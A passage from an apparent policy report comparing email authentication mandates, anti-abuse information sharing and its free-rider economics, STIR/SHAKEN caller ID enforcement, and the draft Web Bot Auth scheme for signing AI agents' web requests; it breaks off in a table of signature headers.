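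However, most email marketers did only what the rules required. Valimail reports, without giving percentages, that most chose the policy "none" and did not ask for reports. Such a record satisfies Google but adds little protection against the forger in the bank example. Google could have required a stricter policy, but senders might then have blocked their own newsletters. Accepting "none" as the minimum helps explain why so many senders could comply quickly and why so few gained full protection.

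In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders did not know about the rules, although many of them may send too little mail for the rules to apply.

### A government deadline

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required more of a much smaller group. On 16 October 2017 it issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which civilian federal agencies must by law obey. *BOD 18-01*, published by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave agencies 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address to receive reports. They had a year from the date of the directive to move to "reject". Each agency had to report its progress every 30 days, and DHS scanned agency domains to check.

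Two email security companies, Valimail and Agari, counted the results when the deadline arrived. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) gives Valimail's count, and Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives Agari's figures.

| Counted by | Measure | October 2017 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valimail | Domains that met the DMARC requirement | 4% | 57% |
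| Agari | Domains with a "reject" policy | under 10% | 74% |
| Agari | Domains with any DMARC record | about 18% | 85% |

The companies checked different lists of domains (1,315 for Valimail and 1,144 for Agari), which may explain part of the gap. Both found a steep rise in a single year. A DHS official described a similar rise, from 8% to 67% (Davis, 2018, *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline*).

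*The Coverage Gap* put the rise at from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. The later figure fits a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. That report, *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed*, used DHS scans from May 2019 and found that agencies had completed between about 83% and 99% of the work on each email and web requirement, including those for DMARC.

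The 14% figure is less certain. It matches the Internet Society's finding in late 2017 that 14% of top federal agencies were enforcing DMARC, while a larger share, still under 40%, had begun to adopt it. If the 91% figure counts every domain with a DMARC record, the comparison mixes enforcement with adoption and exaggerates the rise. Even so, all the counts show that most federal domains adopted DMARC within about a year and a half.

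In May 2019 only six of 83 agencies had met every email and web requirement on every domain. A single neglected server could disqualify an agency, and one agency had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. More than 50 agencies also relied on email suppliers that did not let them switch off an outdated encryption method. Many agencies struggled with DMARC because its setup was complex.

Domains that sent no mail were the easiest to protect, because their owners could tell providers to reject everything from them without losing a message. Valimail found much higher compliance among these domains, so the overall percentages overstate how many agencies had found and authenticated all their real senders.

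The directive did not cover defence and intelligence agencies, so they offer a rough comparison. Axios reports that almost none of them met the directive's standard by the deadline. They differ from civilian agencies in other ways, but they had access to the same technology and public advice. The gap between the two groups is hard to explain without the directive.

DHS also made agencies' progress visible to their leaders. CISA's *Enhance Email & Web Security* recommends weekly scorecards to encourage competition, and warns that adoption usually levels off at 90–95%. *The Coverage Gap* likewise argues that a law needs technical requirements that outsiders can check. In Chile, a national cybersecurity law had been in force since January 2025, but 766 of the 915 organisations designated as vital had faulty email authentication. The government had designated them only in December 2025, so they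 had had little time to respond.

Google's rules reached more senders than DHS's but required much less of them. DHS could demand a "reject" policy because it had authority over a known list of agencies and could help them one by one, but it could not bind anyone else. Google had no legal authority over senders, but it could set conditions for every company in the world that wanted to email Gmail users.

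### The cost to small senders

A threshold of 5,000 messages a day exempts most small organisations, but some cross it by accident. Google adds together all mail from the same primary domain, so a business that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain counts as a bulk sender. The status is permanent, so a charity that emails 6,000 Gmail users once remains a bulk sender even if it never does so again.

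Large companies can hire specialists to meet the rules, but CISA found that many organisations, particularly small ones, lacked the expertise to set up DMARC. It also found that DMARC reports were extremely difficult to read without a special tool. People who run mailing lists and forwarding services must also add ARC headers to messages sent to Google, although Google does not require those messages to align.

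Senders can also have mail blocked when they believe they have complied. One commented beneath Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that Outlook.com was blocking its messages even though they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and called the problem "business-critical". DMARC passes only if the From domain aligns, so the misalignment that another commenter suggested could explain the block only if the sender had misread its results. Otherwise, Microsoft had blocked mail that met its published rules. Microsoft has also told senders of a fault that may cause it to reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates.

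Such complaints show that mistakes can seriously harm a sender, but not how common the mistakes are. Google's figures don't measure this either, because they count unauthenticated messages rather than wanted messages that failed to arrive.

The providers reply that they ask for little and that everyone benefits. Kumaran called the rules "basic email hygiene", said that many senders already met most of them, and pointed out that Google had built them on open standards. In *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, Microsoft said it wanted to protect inboxes and push the industry towards best practices. Google also offers a dashboard where senders can check whether they comply.

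This is a fair defence of the current requirements, most of which engineers had recommended for years, but it does not address who decides future ones. Google expects to eventually require the From domain to align with both SPF and DKIM, which the DMARC standard does not require. If Gmail blocks a bulk sender's mail, the sender can ask Google for help, but Google considers the request only if the sender already meets all its rules.

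## Anti-abuse information sharing, its free riders and its enforcement

A mail provider can use authentication to identify the domain that sent a message, but not to judge whether to trust the domain's owner. Other companies often have evidence about the owner. A gang that impersonated one bank last week may impersonate another this week, and the first bank could warn the second. Companies have organised such warnings for more than twenty years, with mixed results. Shared data has helped most when a scheme's members faced the same attackers. In the open schemes that researchers have measured, a few members did nearly all the work.

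### M3AAWG

Email companies do much of this work through the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association that began in 2004 and has more than 200 members. *M3AAWG Liaison Summary* (Leiba and Gondwana, 2025) lists internet and mobile providers, hosting companies, large brands, governments and researchers among the group's membership categories. Companies that send bulk mail for clients also belong, so they can talk to the companies that block such mail.

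Talking openly about abuse can embarrass a company, because a hosting company that explains how criminals used its servers, for example, is admitting a failure in front of rivals and customers. M3AAWG therefore says that "What happens in M3AAWG stays in M3AAWG" (M3AAWG, 2016) and applies the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Members also write best-practice documents, and the group publishes many of them. The IETF reissued one, on handling complaints about email, as RFC 6449 in 2011. In February 2024 the group had a new AI committee, co-chaired by CableLabs, the cable industry's research body.

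### Feedback loops

A feedback loop sends complaints to the company that can act on them. If a retailer has joined Yahoo's loop and a Yahoo user marks its newsletter as spam, Yahoo sends the retailer a report, and the retailer takes that user off its list. Yahoo uses the newsletter's DKIM signature to identify the domain whose owner should get the report, so the loop depends on authentication.

Many loops use the Abuse Reporting Format, which the IETF published in 2010 as RFC 5965. A report has three parts: a short explanation for a human reader, a set of labelled lines for software, and a copy of the message or its headers. The labelled lines might include "Feedback-Type: abuse", the sending IP address and the domain. Because the format is standard, the retailer can use one program to handle reports from many providers.

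Both companies benefit directly, because Yahoo's users get less unwanted mail and the retailer keeps its complaint rate below the level at which providers block it. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, the private benefit b can exceed the cost c even if nobody else takes part. But a spammer can exploit the arrangement by removing only the people who complain, which lowers its complaint rate while it keeps mailing everyone else.

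A site could report a misbehaving agent to its operator in the same way, provided that the agent's request identified the operator.

### Blocklists

A blocklist works without the offender's cooperation. Spamhaus, one of the best-known blocklist operators, publishes lists of IP addresses and domains that it links to spam and other abuse. Mail servers check these lists through the DNS. For a message from 192.0.2.10, the server reverses the four numbers and looks up 10.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. If Spamhaus has listed the address, the lookup returns a code that identifies the list, and the server can refuse the message. Otherwise, the DNS replies that the name does not exist.

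M3AAWG can only advise a hosting company that tolerates spammers, but Spamhaus can put the company on a blocklist. Mailbox providers that choose to act on the list do the blocking, which can cut off the company's customers from many mailboxes at once. The company then has a strong reason to remove the spammers and ask Spamhaus to lift the listing.

*The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) contrasts such lists, where one organisation reports to many, with threat exchanges, where many members report to each other. A list's publisher can control its quality and charge for access, but users depend on the publisher's judgement. An exchange draws on more companies' observations, but its members can't tell how accurate each other's reports are, and any of them can take data without adding any.

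### Why two firms may both hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied this temptation using a model of two firms in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. The following example uses a simple version of their model.

Suppose each firm, on its own, would spend $100,000 a year detecting attacks. It stops there because another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. If a firm shares half of what it learns, each dollar it spends gives the other firm 50 cents' worth of detection. Suppose also that a firm that shares spends $5,000 a year preparing reports.

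If both share, each spends s on detection and receives s/2 from the other. They have the same protection as before when

s + s/2 = 100,000,

so s is about $66,700. With the cost of reports, each pays about $71,700 and saves $28,300. If only one firm shares, it gets no help and pays $105,000. The other receives $50,000 worth of detection and needs to spend only $50,000 of its own.

| Annual cost to a firm | If the other firm shares | If the other firm withholds |
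|---|---|---|
| It shares | $71,700 | $105,000 |
| It withholds | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both firms get the same protection in all four cases, so only the costs matter. Withholding is cheaper for each firm whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and pay $100,000 each, although both would pay less if they both shared.

The cost of preparing reports adds to the incentive to withhold them, but the incentive exists even without that cost. Gordon and colleagues assume that sharing is free, and the firms in their model still withhold information. A firm that receives less help spends more on its own detection, and if it shares the results, the firm that withheld benefits from the extra spending. If reports were free in the example, withholding would cut a firm's costs from $66,700 to $50,000 if the other firm shared, and would not change them if the other firm did not.

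Even with an enforceable agreement to share, the two firms would spend less on detection than is best for them jointly, because each would ignore the losses that its detection prevents at the other. The model also leaves out that a firm may withhold information because it could win customers when its rival suffers a breach.

Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an industry sharing centre after a security incident, and about 48% said it notified nobody. In *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, Zafar and Au (2013) argued that a failure to encourage sharing had seriously undermined the financial industry's centre.

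### Take-down companies that kept their lists private

Banks hire take-down companies to get fake copies of their websites removed. In 2008 each company compiled its own list of phishing sites, which it sold but did not exchange with the others. If company B found a site impersonating one of company A's clients, A might never hear of it.

*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies, and monitored every site to see when it disappeared. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that the take-down company responsible did not know about more than a third of the pages impersonating its clients. The researchers' summary in Light Blue Touchpaper, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*,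 reports that such sites lasted about five days longer, and that sites the company found out about late lasted about two days longer.

The gap was also wide for an impersonated company that supplied its own data. *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?* (Clayton, 2008) reports that fake sites on free web hosts lasted an average of 4.3 hours if the company knew about them and 114.7 hours if it did not. Clayton also estimated how much money the fake sites put at risk over six months, and how much they would have put at risk if the two take-down companies had shared their lists.

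| | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Expected with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Cost of not sharing | $163 million | $3.5 million |

The published estimate for the two companies together was $326 million a year. These figures are rough. People reach a phishing site through a link in a message, so a site that stays up after the messages stop may catch few more victims. The sites that one company missed may also have differed from the others in ways that kept them up longer. Still, a difference of several days is large, and a take-down company cannot request the removal of a site it does not know about.

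A straight exchange of lists would have helped Company A's clients far more than Company B's, so B had little commercial reason to agree to one. A had bigger clients, and it missed a larger share of sites for larger banks. B may also have had a better list.

Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that finding phishing sites quickly requires heavy investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give their results to weaker rivals, they would leave the business and banks could hire only the worst. Antivirus companies had shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s without destroying their industry, but Olson rejected the comparison. Moore tried and failed to persuade take-down companies to share.

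Companies were more willing to share data when they faced a common enemy. When one gang, Avalanche, became responsible for most phishing, security companies and the firms it impersonated met in Seattle and began to share data they had kept private. Several of them would then press the same domain registrar to act on each new fake site. According to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*, they took sites down much faster than before.

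### How much shared data helps

Even companies that want to share data about abuse may get limited use from each other's data. Thomas and colleagues tested this inside Google, where six services had no commercial reason to withhold data from each other. The services included Gmail, YouTube and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. Over two weeks in April 2015, the six services reported 45 million IP addresses for abuse such as spam, fake accounts and malware.

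An average service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic by using the other services' reports, but the benefit varied widely. Other services' reports covered at most 13% of Gmail's spam but 43% of the attempts to create fake accounts. The 43% figure was based on addresses that had failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software, which people often fail too. When the researchers counted only addresses that failed at least 90% of their tests, the share fell to 10%.

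Blocking the reported addresses would have harmed innocent people, because 62% of the addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Blocking by address could have stopped an estimated 6–16% of legitimate new users from opening accounts, although the estimates of wrongly blocked traffic are upper bounds. Reports also went out of date quickly, because about two-thirds of the addresses were abusive for only one day and the average device used 20 different addresses in two weeks.

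These results are consistent with Moore and Clayton's. A phishing site is fake regardless of which take-down company finds it, and its web address identifies what to remove. Google's services, by contrast, each faced different kinds of abuse and had to identify the culprits by IP address. Companies that exchanged reports about an authenticated operator would avoid much of the problem with IP addresses, because the operator's name would stay the same when its agents moved to new ones.

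The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, the largest open exchange that researchers have studied, began in March 2020. It asked volunteers to report pandemic-related online crime, published a free blocklist, and attracted more than 4,000 members in three months. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers and followed its blocklist until July 2020.

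Of the 738 users in the coalition's main group for submitting data, only 47 contributed any, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. More than 60,000 IP addresses had downloaded the blocklist by May. An IP address is not the same as an organisation, but the list clearly had far more users than contributors. Security companies supplied most of the data instead.

The coalition also had to check what strangers submitted. It accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten of the 84 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies, had already flagged it. This kept mistakes low but excluded many new discoveries, which were the reason for the project. Only about 5% of user-submitted domains reached the list, and 2.6% of the listed domains contained a word related to the pandemic.

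A registrar, a domain registry or Google Safe Browsing had acted on 58.4% of the domains before the coalition listed them. The list gave defenders earlier warning, or their only warning, about the other 41.6%. It did the same for 74.9% of the listed domains with pandemic-related names. Quad9, a DNS service that blocks malicious domains, at one point blocked only 30% of the domains on the list, but it blocked nearly all of them after it started using the list in May.

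The coalition produced something useful despite its free riders. It depended on volunteers and on companies that set aside their usual commercial caution in an emergency, and by July activity had dwindled.

### Making members contribute

The usual remedy for free riding is to give data only to companies that provide some. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of 33 security firms at the time of Bouwman and colleagues' study, works this way. In the two-firm example, this rule removes the $50,000 option, because a firm that withholds data gets no help. Each firm then faces $71,700 if it shares and $100,000 if it doesn't, so it shares.

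A strict contribution rule excludes many of the companies that most need help, because a small shop may have no reports that anyone wants. Members can also meet a quota with poor data, and it is hard to tell whether a company has held back its best findings. Small groups can manage this better, because members know each other and can compare results. But they see less of the abuse, and outsiders get no direct benefit from what the members learn.

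Payments can encourage companies with unequal data to share it. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore proposed that take-down companies send their lists to a trusted third party, which would pass them to every member and keep accounts. Suppose company A finds 200 sites impersonating B's client that B missed, and B finds 100 impersonating A's client that A missed. B would pay A a fee for the difference of 100 sites. The company that finds more sites would earn money from sharing, which answers part of Olson's objection.

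Fees create opportunities to cheat. A company could claim that it had already found a site it had just seen on the shared list. Moore suggested planting false entries to catch companies that did this. A reader pointed out that a dishonest company could set up phishing sites itself and collect the fee for finding them. Another, from the take-down company PhishLabs, thought such cheating unlikely but noted that take-down companies often got their data from internet providers under contracts that forbade them to share it.

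Gordon and colleagues proposed a more ambitious payment scheme. Suppose a breach at firm 2 would cost it $1 million, and the yearly chance of one is 5% if both firms do what is best for them jointly. The sharing organisation would pay firm 1 $50,000 a year, but charge it $1 million in any year when firm 2 suffered a breach. If firm 1 withheld information and the chance rose to 8%, its expected charge would be $80,000, which is $30,000 more than it was paid. Firm 1 would therefore take firm 2's losses as seriously as its own. In practice, the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affected the other's risk. Few firms would also accept that they might have to pay $1 million for someone else's breach.

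### Antitrust and the 2015 Act

Companies also hesitate to share because they fear being sued. A customer might object that a report disclosed personal data, or a business might claim that a false report had ruined it. Antitrust law is another worry, because regulators are suspicious when competitors exchange information privately. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which reassured companies but did not give them immunity.

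The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by protecting companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing technical evidence of attacks, and by exempting such sharing from antitrust law. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act reduces the legal risk of sharing but does not require it, so the temptation to free ride remains.

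The Act would also cover only part of what sites might want to tell each other about agents. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, which could include an agent ignoring a shop's ban on automated purchases. The Act does not permit boycotts either. Two shops could exchange evidence that an operator's agents were trying stolen passwords, but they would take a legal risk if they agreed to refuse all that operator's agents.

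Even this limited protection is insecure, because Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). One lapse came during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). The latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

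The dispute has lasted more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Business groups are trying to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Until Congress agrees on a long-term renewal, a company that signs a five-year sharing contract can't know whether the Act will protect it for the whole term.

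### Sharing among AI companies

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit in AI models, threats to those models, and model capabilities that could cause serious harm.

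In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on answers extracted from theirs. Like the companies that Avalanche attacked, the three had a common opponent. According to the report, uncertainty about antitrust law still limited what they shared.

The Forum's agreement mainly covers dangers to and from AI models, rather than the everyday conduct of agents on other companies' sites. Most of the shops and publishers that receive agents' requests do not belong to the Forum. If an agent tries stolen passwords at one shop, the agreement gives that shop no way to warn other shops.

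## Caller ID authentication: a standard required by law

Since 2021, US law has required telephone carriers to authenticate the numbers that appear on caller ID. Carriers do this with STIR/SHAKEN, which uses digital signatures much as DKIM does for email. In STIR/SHAKEN, however, the caller's carrier signs for the caller and states how much it knows about the caller. The largest carriers now sign most of the calls they exchange. Many other calls still arrive unsigned, and some carriers have vouched for callers they had not checked.

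### How a carrier signs a call

Caller ID has the same weakness as the From line of an email, because the caller can supply any number. A fraudster can display a bank's main number, for example. Carriers can't simply forbid callers from displaying a number other than their own, since a branch of the bank may have good reason to display the main number too.

Suppose the bank calls a customer. Its carrier chooses one of three grades to show how far it can vouch for the bank's right to use the number. It then writes a short record called a PASSporT, which contains the calling number, the carrier's name and the grade, and signs the record with its private key. The message that sets up the call carries the record and the address of the matching public key, and any carriers in between pass them on. The customer's carrier fetches the key, checks the signature and uses the result to help decide whether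 to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The grades are called attestation levels. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the criteria for each.

| Level | Can the carrier identify its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
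| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No | No |

Only the carrier that puts a call onto the network may sign it at level A or B. A carrier that receives a call from abroad must use C. Even an A-level signature does not show that the caller is honest. A carrier can truthfully give an A to a fraudster who rents a number under a real name, just as a spammer can pass DMARC from its own domain.

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the industry set up in 2018, sets the rules for which carriers may sign calls. An approved carrier receives a token and uses it to get a certificate from one of 11 authorised companies. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its token will eventually be unable to sign calls.

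### The TRACED Act and the database

In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to make carriers implement STIR/SHAKEN on their Internet Protocol (IP) networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines until June 2023, because the cost was high relative to their revenue. It later moved the deadline up to June 2022 for small carriers without their own network facilities, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. In 2022 and 2023 it also required carriers that bring in foreign calls and the first intermediate carrier in a chain to sign calls.

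By December 2025, only two hardship exemptions remained for carriers with IP networks, according to the FCC (2025). One covers small satellite carriers, and just nine companies claim it. The other covers carriers that cannot obtain a token, and FCC staff found 338 filings that claimed it without adequately explaining why it applied.

To enforce the law, the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. Every carrier must now certify there whether it signs calls and describe how it keeps illegal calls off its network. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Carriers may accept calls directly only from other carriers listed in the database. By removing a company, the FCC can therefore cut it off from the whole US telephone network, whereas Gmail can refuse a sender's mail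 only for its own users.

### Calls that lose their signatures

STIR/SHAKEN works only on IP networks. Older telephone equipment cannot carry the signed record, so the record is lost if even one link between two modern carriers is old. If a call passes through three connections, each with an 80% chance of using IP, the signed record has about a 51% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the first carrier signs every call.

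The share of calls that arrive signed depends heavily on whose calls are counted. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, collects data from hundreds of carriers that use its products. In its sample, 42.8% of calls arrived signed over the six months to January 2025. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* reports that the share fell to 38.0% that month, the lowest in 18 months, although participation in signing was rising strongly. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* puts the share at 41.7%, with 30.1% of calls signed at level A, 3.3% at B and 8.3% at C.

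The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) used the January figure to estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed at the start arrived unsigned. This is an upper limit because it includes calls that were never signed.

The largest carriers did much better. TNS, which sells robocall detection, found that seven of them signed 85% of the calls they exchanged in 2025, and that 93% of the signed calls were at level A. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of calls were signed. The mandate therefore worked best when every company carrying a call had a modern network.

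A carrier can't fix this by upgrading only its own equipment. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations for competitive carriers, told the FCC that a lack of IP connections along the call's path undermines signing. When the FCC asked how well STIR/SHAKEN worked, eight respondents cited older links as a problem and five cited improper A-level signatures, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Losing the signature also harms honest callers, because a carrier may label their unsigned calls as spam.

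Older links may also help dishonest carriers hide. A signature names the company that made it, and TransNexus suspects in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* that some signers deliberately route calls over older links to remove their names.

The TRACED Act exempts older networks until a workable way to authenticate their calls is reasonably available. In April 2025 the FCC proposed ending the exemption, but it was still in force in May 2026. The proposal, summarised in Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, would give carriers two years to move to IP or adopt another method. One candidate, described in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025), is to send the signed record separately over the internet, so that the customer's carrier can collect it when the call arrives. This lets the record bypass an old link, but the carriers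 at both ends must use a shared service to store and retrieve it.

### Carriers that vouched for strangers

Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic primary, voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to encourage them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of these calls A-level signatures, relying on its customer's own assurance that the customer could use the number.

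Industry data filed with the FCC suggest that other carriers do the same:

| Measured by | Calls examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls that spoofed 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A- or B-level signature |
| TNS | Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | Certain top carriers gave 8% an A; other carriers gave 57% an A |
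| Numeracle | Illegal calls | 48% had an A |
| Numeracle | Robocalls from the most prolific signers of robocalls | 93.4% had an A |

The TNS figures are the clearest evidence of false vouching. Nobody has the right to call from an invalid number, so every A on such a call is wrong. The bankers' figure is weaker evidence because it combines A with B, and a carrier can truthfully give a B when it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. Numeracle's figures don't separate false signatures from true ones, since some robocallers use their own numbers. TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* shows little recent change, with signed robocalls mostly steady at all three levels.

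In a traceback, an industry group investigates a suspicious call by asking each carrier in turn where it got the call, until it reaches the source. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of cases. About 75 cases involved a spoofed number with an A-level signature, and some 45 involved such calls from a hacked calling platform. In about 1,000 cases, a carrier further along the path had supplied an A- or B-level signature, although the standard reserves those levels for the carrier that puts the call on the network. A few carriers signed with certificates that had already been revoked.

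Some wrong signatures are probably honest mistakes. A business may rent its number from one carrier and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. It may also buy service from a reseller, so the signing carrier knows only the reseller. But carriers also have an incentive to give an A. Attestation levels feed into the software carriers use to decide which calls to block or label, so an A can help a customer's calls get through, and carriers earn more when they carry more calls.

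In its 2026 proposals, the FCC first attributes most improper signatures to vague criteria, but then names dishonest carriers as the main cause. To address both, the proposed rules would specify the checks that each level requires, make resellers choose the level for their own customers' calls, and require carriers to investigate any company that sends them traffic.

An FCC rule published in August 2025 lets a carrier hire another company to do the technical work of signing calls, but the carrier must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate (FCC, 2025). The signature then identifies the carrier that made the decision, which makes it easier to know whom to punish.

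### Fewer complaints about spoofing

The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, counts consumer complaints to the agency. One complaint can appear in more than one column.

| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Robocalls and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
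| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 28% for robocalls and 25% for sales calls. Signatures target spoofing, so one would expect spoofing complaints to fall the most if signatures helped. Complaints about robocalls and sales calls rose again in 2024 while spoofing complaints kept falling, possibly because some callers had switched to numbers of their own. But people may also have grown tired of complaining, and carriers were blocking more calls under other rules during the same years, so one can't tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to STIR/SHAKEN.

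### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose a carrier earns g a year from a dishonest customer, and vouching for that customer carries a yearly chance p of a penalty that costs the carrier F. Vouching pays when

g > pF.

If g is $200,000 and removal from the database would cost an established carrier $1 million, the carrier gains by vouching if the chance of removal is below 20%. Even certain removal will not deter a shell company that was set up to carry robocalls and can start again under a new name for $20,000. These numbers are invented, but the FCC has had trouble with both the chance of removal (p) and the loss it causes (F).

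Fines have done little to raise F. In 2024 the FCC imposed a $6 million penalty on Steve Kramer, who was behind the New Hampshire calls, and proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, which later settled. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties that year under the law that covers robocalls and spoofing. Enforcement was also slow. The FCC warned a carrier called Veriwave about suspected illegal calls in April 2024 and got no answer, but by July it had only issued a second warning.

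Removal has since become much more common. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their database filings or explain why it should not remove them. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. In November 2026 it cut off the eight companies in that headline, which had failed to answer repeated traceback requests. According to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026), carriers must answer these requests within 24 hours, and the rest of the industry had two days to stop accepting the eight companies' calls.

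The FCC's enforcement and other orders also changed who may sign calls, leading to the removal of many authorised carriers in 2025 and the addition of many others, according to STI-GA (2026). Individual carriers have sometimes been slow to act against the companies that send them calls. The consumer group NCLC told the FCC that tracebacks had repeatedly identified one company, SK Telco, as a source of scam calls, and that other carriers kept accepting its traffic.

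A few carriers seem to be responsible for most illegal calls. In an analysis by ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. Removing them would help a great deal if they stayed out, but a removed company can file again under another name. Under rules summarised by Orrick (2026), filing costs $100, and the base fine for false information is $10,000.

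In July 2026 the FCC asked whether new filers should also have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. The bank would check the company first, and the FCC would be more likely to collect its fines. If the letter of credit meant the shell company stood to lose another $400,000, F would rise to $420,000, and vouching would become unprofitable once the chance of removal passed about 48%. The FCC also asked whether to waive the requirement for companies that have operated for three years. An honest new carrier would still have to find a bank to back it before it could connect its first call.

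## Web Bot Auth: how an agent signs its web requests

Web Bot Auth adds signatures to web requests, as DKIM does to email. An operator signs the requests its agent sends, and the site checks each signature with a public key from the operator's domain. US law requires such signing for phone calls but not for web requests, and the IETF has not finished the standard. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta already sign some of their requests, and Cloudflare and Akamai check signatures for the sites they protect.

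*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft dated 1 September 2026, sets out the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft takes most of its cryptography from RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. It adds rules about what an automated client must sign and where a site can find the key.

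### Keys and the directory

The operator first generates a private key and a public key. The draft's examples use RSA, shown earlier with the primes 3 and 11, and Ed25519, a newer method with much shorter keys. The draft forbids the operator and the site from sharing a single secret key, because the site could then forge requests in the operator's name. An operator that wants sites to tell two of its agents apart should give each agent its own key and directory.

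The directory is a file that lists the operator's public keys. An operator that controls signer.example.com publishes it at a fixed address on that domain:

signer.example.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory

Each key's entry gives the key's type and the public key itself, and can give start and end dates. The draft's sample key is valid for 30 days. Each key's ID, called a thumbprint, is a short code that anyone can compute from the public key, so an operator can't give its key a misleading ID.

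Sites recognise the operator by the directory's address, so the operator can change its keys without losing that recognition. It lists the old and new keys together for a while, then removes the old one. The directory's address also stays the same when an agent moves to another IP address, so a site can keep a lasting record of complaints under that address.

### The three headers

A web request carries headers, which are labelled lines of information for the site. The draft's sample request is for the page /path/to/resource on origin.example.com, and three of its headers concern the signature.

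| Header | Content in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where to find the operator's keys |
| Signature-Input | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The parts of the request that the signature covers |
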